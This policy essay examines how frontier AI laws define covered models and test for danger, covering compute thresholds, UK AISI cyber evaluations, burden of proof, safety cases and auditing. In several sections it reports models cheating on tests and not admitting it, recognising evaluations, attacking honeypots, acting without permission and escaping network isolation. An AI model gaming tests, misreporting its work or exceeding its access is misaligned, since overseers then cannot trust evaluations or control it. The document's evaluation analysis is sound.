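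A model can also do better after training if it gets more time to work on a problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has compared the benefit to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. That is a developer's claim about its own method, but even a far smaller gain would matter, because this computing happens after the regulator has finished counting training compute. According to *Beyond Training*, neither the EU's threshold nor Executive Order 14110's covers computation at the time of use. A threshold on training compute also doesn't distinguish between one copy of a model and many copies working together, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

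A developer can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate answers generated by a large one. By the formula, training a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Generating 1 trillion of those tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model above, at about two operations per parameter per token, adds 4 × 10²³. The EU counts the compute used to produce synthetic data, but the total is still only 10²⁴, a tenth of its threshold. The small model would exceed the threshold only if the law also counted the compute used to train the large one.

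New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, computing for the small model here would have cost about $700,000.

Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, and its original developer can't recall the copies. A rule may cover that developer but not the people who change the model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, republished by PPC Land (2025), treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer in its own right only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the cutoff is about 10²⁵. Someone could remove the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

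### Compute as a first filter

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds may soon be obsolete. She also argues that anyone who relies on them overestimates how well researchers can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

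Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They describe compute as a very crude proxy for risk, because it predicts how accurately a model fits its data, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risk, and each link is imperfect. If, for example, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

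They reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. In their view it should only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and test results should then decide which precautions the developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should not settle high-stakes decisions. Other laws use crude filters in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

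As a first filter, compute has advantages that better measures of danger lack. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, so it has time to tighten security around the run. Using less compute to avoid the law would normally make the model worse, while a company might be able to lower its score on a particular test without making the model much less useful. The filter also exempts most developers, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes as one of its main benefits.

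The EU's law works partly as Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets or will meet the threshold. Meeting the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk (roughly, a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market), and the developer can argue that its model poses none. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) likewise argues that high capability is necessary but not sufficient for the label.

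This reply answers the complaint about harmless models better than the one about dangerous models. A developer whose harmless model is caught by the filter loses some time but can then show that the model is safe, whereas nobody has a duty to look again at a dangerous model that the filter misses. The models of late 2024 made such misses more likely. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but o1 appeared within months. They had also said that regulators should add other measures, such as capability tests or numbers of users, if the link weakened.

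### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers rather than particular models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities, whichever model they involved.

One argument for regulating companies, and not only individual models, is that some of the worst failures have little to do with any single model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet a new employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Danger can also come from combining two models, such as a skilled agent that knows little biology and a weaker model that has dangerous biological data. Regulators who assess each model separately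 could miss all of these problems.

One argument for regulating whole AI companies, rather than individual models, compares medicines with banks. An approved drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve one product at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. On this view, frontier AI is more like banking, because developers constantly change their models, connect them to new tools and use them internally.

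Covering companies also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust or combine existing models, so a law that required a disclosure for each new model would have to define how large a change makes a model new. Under a company rule, the developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it is training or using. Legislators would also need to revise the threshold less often, because the list of companies that spend $1 billion a year changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

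The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to how the law should deal with models behind the frontier, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

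American laws have mostly combined a company test with a model test. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute line, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A frontier developer has more duties if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before, which makes it a "large frontier developer". New York has adopted the same revenue line. But most of SB 53's duties concern frontier models, so a capable model below the compute line can fall outside them even if its developer is covered.

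Revenue is easier to check than research spending, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it is a worse guide to which companies are at the frontier. A start-up that spends $2 billion on training and has not yet sold anything would escape a $500 million revenue threshold, but a $1 billion spending threshold would cover it. A revenue threshold alone would also cover thousands of supermarkets and manufacturers, so the laws need a second condition.

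A self-regulatory body of the kind Hassabis suggested would need a definition too. Lawfare describes a version, now under consideration in the Trump administration, whose rules would bind every frontier developer, so somebody would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

### Capability triggers and designation

A law could apply to any model with a specified dangerous capability, rather than rely on proxies. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would base a developer's duties on what its system can do, and that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current, partly because definitions in different laws may otherwise diverge.

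A capability trigger would catch a cheap but dangerous model that compute and revenue thresholds would miss. However, it depends on tests that take time, produce results that experts dispute, and can't be run until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. A compute or spending threshold avoids this, because the duty to test applies whatever the developer expects to find.

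Letting an agency update the definition raises a legal problem in the United States. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any agency decision of great economic or political importance. An agency that extended a rule from five developers to fifty might have to show that Congress had clearly authorised the change.

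Regulators can deal with exceptions by designating particular models. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria that include the model's size, training data and number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a tenth of the EU's general threshold, but it would have been ten times the biology threshold in Executive Order 14110.

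A separate compute threshold for biological models might cover far too many developers. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters more. Designating individual models avoids this problem, but the regulator has to know that a model exists and have staff who can make the case for designating it. The next table shows how the main triggers would apply to five kinds of developer.

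| Case | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ and $500 million in revenue | Over $1 billion in research spending | Capability trigger or designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with a very large model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if tests show danger |
| Small reasoning model from the same company | Missed | Company covered, model may escape | Covered | Only if tests show danger |
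| Rich start-up with a very large model and no sales | Covered | Missed | Covered | Only if tests show danger |
| Small firm with a distilled or modified model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Only if someone tests it |
| Specialised biology model from a small firm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Only if someone tests it |

For large developers, a rule that covers the whole company once it passes either a compute or a spending threshold would work better than a compute threshold applied to each model. One run above 10²⁶, or $1 billion of research spending, could bring in the whole company, including its smaller models and those it uses only internally. The rule would also cover the start-up with no sales. It would still miss the small firms in the last two rows, and a regulator could designate only the firms it had already heard of. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁴ would automatically cover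 ESM3 and the distilled model, but also many harmless models that the regulator would have to examine.

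## Testing whether a model is dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a model a task that resembles part of a serious crime or accident and records how far it gets. In April 2026, UK AISI told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to take over a simulated company network, and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That result was enough to justify warning businesses, but it would have been a weak basis for a legal decision, because ten attempts are a small sample and a simulation omits many real-world conditions.

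### From a feared harm to a decision

Evaluators first have to choose which harm to test for. The Last Ones, the simulation that Mythos Preview completed, starts with an attacker who already has access to a company's network and wants control of all of it, so it doesn't test how the attacker gained that access. It also measures what a model can do without human help. Measuring how much the model helps a human criminal would require human participants.

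Testers then build tasks that stand in for the harm. The AI Security Institute uses short puzzles to test one hacking skill at a time, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Real attacks combine many skills, so the institute also uses The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off alarms.

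A badly matched task can also hide a model's ability. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined criminal would do the same. UK AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A higher limit would probably have raised its score, so testers have to decide how many tokens a realistic attacker would use. They also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, which tests the product customers will use, or switch them off to see what the model could do for someone who got past them.

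Testers can score a simulated attack by whether the model takes over the network or by how many steps it completes. In one 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero if only full takeovers counted. Counting steps gives a government earlier warning, but a model that completes half the steps may still be a long way from doing harm.

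Finally, someone compares the score with a threshold and decides what to do. OpenAI's highest level for hacking ability is "Critical". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It can also reach it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A tester still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

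Governments must still decide what should happen when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model that reaches its Critical threshold if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and requires safeguards during development too. A law could impose a ban after the same test result, or only require the company to tell the government.

### What ten attempts can show

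Suppose a law restricted any model that would complete The Last Ones more than half the time. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 suggest a rate of 30%, but a model can have a lucky or unlucky run. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, which contains the underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 out of 10 it runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about 1 set of ten attempts in 40. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. (The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.)

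The legal threshold of 50% lies well inside that interval. A model exactly at the threshold would score 3 or lower in about one in six sets of ten attempts, so nobody could say with confidence which side of it Mythos Preview was on.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88% for its success rate. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one between their results would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. UK AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger, because it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had improved the model without renaming it, so a legal test would have to specify which version a result applies to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*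 (2026) describes a dispute over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, and some of the conflicting readings came from tests of different versions.

More attempts would narrow the interval. If Mythos Preview had kept succeeding 30% of the time, the interval would still have included 50% after 20 attempts, but would have just excluded it after 30. The extra attempts need not cost much. On a harder simulation, Zero Energy, a typical run with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 30 runs would cost about $5,000, which even CAISI could afford.

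Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved the test, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 74% to 100%, so a regulator could say confidently that the rate on that test was above 50%.

However, a 50% threshold may be too high, because a criminal who can try again needs only one success. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one takeover, and even at 7% the chance is about half, though real defenders might notice the early failures and block later attempts. A legislature worried about persistent attackers might restrict any model that completes the attack even once, a rule that would clearly have covered Mythos Preview. But a lower threshold makes it harder to show that a model is safe, because a model that failed all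 ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

### Errors that more attempts can't fix

The interval measures only the uncertainty due to chance, not how closely the test resembles the real danger. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in between. UK AISI had also turned off a set of Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. Running the test a thousand more times would not have changed any of these conditions.

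These flaws make the simulated network easier to attack than a well-defended real one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The models may also be capable of more than they showed. UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them.

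How testers treat cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the 50% success rate METR usually uses. The model often exploited flaws in the test or broke the rules. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
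|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

If a law applied to models with a horizon above 50 hours, the first method would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol with some confidence and the third would cover it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It's also unclear which would suit a safety rule best. A model that steals the answer shouldn't get credit for writing software well, but someone worried about hacking might count the theft as evidence of that ability.

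METR relied instead on other evidence, including the general trend in AI and test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. Other developers' models cheat too. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when UK AISI asked.

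Tests are also running out of difficult tasks. The longest task in UK AISI's set of self-contained hacking tasks takes a human expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. It has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, with few timings for the longest ones, and estimated the rest.

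A test can also become useless once its answers are public. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have learned some of the answers in training, so the company built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

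### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real work. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. A dangerous model might therefore appear safe, either by behaving well only when it detects a test or by deliberately doing badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous skill.

Good results are hard to interpret if a model may have recognised the test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added "honeypots", security systems that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits better training and may well be right, but a model that had learned to spot a trap would produce the same score.

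GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary testing before release can't resolve this, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking recognition would help testers decide which results to distrust, but it would not show how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

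### A trial in a real laboratory

Biological weapons raise a different problem, because a model that can answer expert questions about viruses may not be able to make anyone competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI can give beginners that competence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

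The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but there were so few successes that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

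Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to complete more steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

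The trial is a good reason to distrust claims that rest only on written biology tests, but it can't show that current models are safe. It ended on 22 August 2025 and its results appeared on 18 February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because users are becoming more skilled and newer biology tools make fewer errors. Beginners are also not the only concern, since experts can more easily recognise and correct a model's mistakes.

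A regulator could not fit a trial like this into a pre-release review, because the laboratory work alone took about twice the 30 days that the US executive order allows. Officials will usually have to decide based on quick computer tests, then use slower trials to find out how misleading those tests are.

### Who has to prove what

When a test leaves the answer uncertain, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. The invented law restricts any model with a true success rate above 50% on a simulated attack. If the government must prove that a model is over that limit, it needs the whole 95% interval to be above 50%, whereas a developer who must prove that the model is under the limit needs the whole interval to be below 50%.

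| Test result | 95% interval | Government must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Release | Release |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Release | Restrict |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Release | Restrict |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | Restrict | Restrict |

Both of Mythos Preview's results would allow release if the government had to prove danger, but lead to restrictions if the developer had to prove safety. The same is true of any result from 2 to 8 successes in 10 attempts, 10 to 20 in 30, or 40 to 60 in 100. The burden of proof therefore matters most when the evidence is weak. A government with poor tests will let most models through under the first rule and hold up most of them under the second.

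OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of the second approach. On 7 August 2026, while still running tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned more testing before any release. On 1 September, after further tests and assessments by experts, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent another 25 days in development without the extra precautions.

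The early caution was justified in that case, at least by OpenAI's own measure. But "cannot rule out" is an easy standard to meet when tests include few difficult tasks. A regulator that applied it to every danger might never clear a new model, even a harmless one. Whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one depends on how much harm each mistake would do. This is why a blanket hold could be better than a poor test in the earlier example of 20 releases.

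The burden of proof also affects who pays for better evidence. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer gains from leaving awkward questions unanswered. A developer that must prove its model is safe has a reason to pay for 30 test runs instead of 10 and to share the logs. But it also has a reason to choose tests that the model will pass, so someone else has to check whether those tests are the right ones.

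### Safety cases

Other industries make companies show that their systems are safe by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following detailed design rules without thinking about the safety of the whole system.

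A safety case states what safety requires, argues that the system meets that requirement, gives the evidence, and specifies the conditions in which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer uses test results to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and the developer must write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance.

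No practical number of tests could show that a risk is as low as 1 in 10 million. Even showing with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 consecutive runs without a failure. A safety case therefore has to combine tests with reasoning about why several safeguards would not fail together. That reasoning gets harder as models improve, because a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm.

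Safety cases are more flexible than detailed rules and rely more on the people who know the model best. A regulator wouldn't have to rewrite the law when a test like ExploitBench stopped working. But it would need experts to judge each argument, which is difficult for a small office. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, though there is little empirical evidence for this, and critics say they can create false confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as "nascent".

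Governments could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases without giving officials the power to block a release. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure, so that regulators can first learn to review the arguments. It would cause less delay than licensing, but a developer with an unconvincing case could still go ahead.

OpenAI has voluntarily moved some way towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and other new requirements, and its *Managing frontier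 AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that these slow its releases.

### What testing has achieved

Testing has led developers to fix some flaws before release, although most detailed accounts come from the companies themselves. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used automated attacks to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on many requests, and strengthened its defences against the ones it found. It then trained another model, Astra, to resist such methods better. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about 1 in 12 of these requests, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring.

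Some flaws appeared only when people used a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A government that tested the model only before its first use would probably have missed the same failures.

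Testing has also stopped a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave these reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base, so cancelling this version did not end the whole project.

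Government tests have been more useful for preparing defenders. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the NCSC advised businesses to treat any assessment of their hacking risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix security flaws within hours rather than days. Tests can also help defenders directly. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers.

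Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself do harm. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after some of its agents acted against real people during the summer, and resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required models to pass those tests before release, the pause would have delayed every model that still had to pass, dangerous or not.

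## Company safety plans and outside auditors

A government that can't run enough tests itself can require developers to manage the danger and have someone else check their work. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In both cases the developer chooses its own auditor. In an experiment with factories in India, audits arranged this way were often false, but a few changes made them much more accurate.

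### Three ways to write a duty

A regulator can require a company to take a specific measure, achieve a specific result, or write a plan and follow it. For frontier AI, the first kind of law might make developers cut off internet access during hacking tests. The second might forbid the release of any model that completes a simulated attack more than half the time. The third would make each developer work out how its models could cause severe harm, write down how it will prevent that harm, and follow that plan.

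*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) names the planning approach and explains when it makes sense. Regulators can prescribe specific measures when companies are similar and their technology is stable, because the same measures then suit them all. They can require a result instead if they can easily test whether companies have achieved it. When neither condition holds, regulators can require companies to write plans, which draws on what the companies know about their own operations. Frontier AI fits this last case well, because developers change their methods often and ten attempts at a test can narrow a model's true success rate only to somewhere between 7% and 65%.

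American meat plants have had to write their own safety plans since the 1990s, when the Department of Agriculture accepted that inspectors could not see or smell microbes on a carcass. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and record whether it stays within that limit. Officials can read the plan and the records, but the plant mostly chooses the limits.

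When companies write their own safety plans, they gain flexibility, but the regulator gives up the power to insist on a particular measure or result. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because officials can penalise them for breaking their promises. Suppose one developer promises to run a hacking test 30 times and runs it only 25 times, while a rival promises 10 runs and completes all 10. Officials can penalise the first developer, even though it ran the test two and a half times as often as its rival.

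A company may also have a reason not to look for problems. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem whose solution would benefit only the public, and the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value is then $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, even before the cost of planning, and the company is better off not looking. A law therefore has to require the planning as well as the follow-through, and officials have to see enough of the planning to notice what is missing.

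Rules that require companies to write plans have a mixed record. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but doesn't make them carry the plans out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of their planned projects anyway. But many such projects save a company money, while a safety test that delays a product usually doesn't. Fish processors did worse. Three years after they were first required to plan for food safety, most still had plans that broke the rules. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that this approach can help the environment, but not reliably enough to be the main way of protecting it.

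A regulator can combine safety plans with other requirements. The Department of Agriculture, for example, also tests meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. In frontier AI, the security of training systems may be the best place to prescribe specific measures. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation, but *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) supports concrete requirements here because much of the work is basic security practice, such as isolating a model from the live internet. Officials would still have to test whether the isolation worked. In September, an internal OpenAI model got limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in how the company had set up its network.

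### What the rules require

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, put it into practice and comply with it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). New York's and Illinois's laws take effect only in January 2027. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says an Illinois framework must cover the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models. Developers must update it every year. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories for a similar written framework.

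Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026), and the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a shift from trusting what developers report to verifying it.

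A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. A year between audits is also a long time in this industry. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be eight times as long by the next audit.

Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start designating and supervising the independent organisations that verify AI risks. A register of these organisations could help developers, insurers and other states identify competent auditors.

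The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems, Broadband Breakfast reported. CAISI would have licensed and supervised the auditors, with $300 million in funding over three years. The maximum fine would have been $1 million per violation per day, about 5% of what Anthropic now spends on staff in a day. Transformer points out that the draft would not have required developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

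The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of what their models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into systems without permission
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and gets problems fixed
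- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They will therefore choose their auditors and decide together what counts as a good audit.

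### Proposals for borrowing expertise

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", which would give outsiders a larger role than checking a plan once or twice a year. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules for its clients and check that they followed them. Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their rules without waiting for a legislature, and competition for clients would encourage them to find cheaper and better methods. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the required outcome.

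Private regulation depends heavily on officials being able to measure outcomes. If they can't measure danger well enough to set a limit for developers, they will also struggle to tell a good private regulator from a lax one. Accidents are too rare to show the difference reliably. Suppose two private regulators have two clients each, and each client's yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under the careful regulator and 5% under the lax one. The careful regulator will see no catastrophes in about 98% of years, but the lax one will also see none in about 90%.

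In an essay in the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that the AI industry as a whole oversee itself through a body like FINRA, the private organisation that most American stockbroking firms must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, fines them and pays for this work with their fees. An AI version could offer industry salaries and hire people who have trained frontier models. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea.

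Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA depends on the government agency above it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy closely to SEC supervision. They cite Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA has policed stockbrokers adequately even with SEC supervision, and expects a FINRA for AI without a similar agency above it to be weaker still.

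If these critics are right, the government would still have to build an expert agency under Hassabis's plan, because the industry body would need one to oversee it from the start. An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which regulates thousands of firms. Each of the five to ten frontier developers would pay a large share of the body's budget and could expect a large say in its rules.

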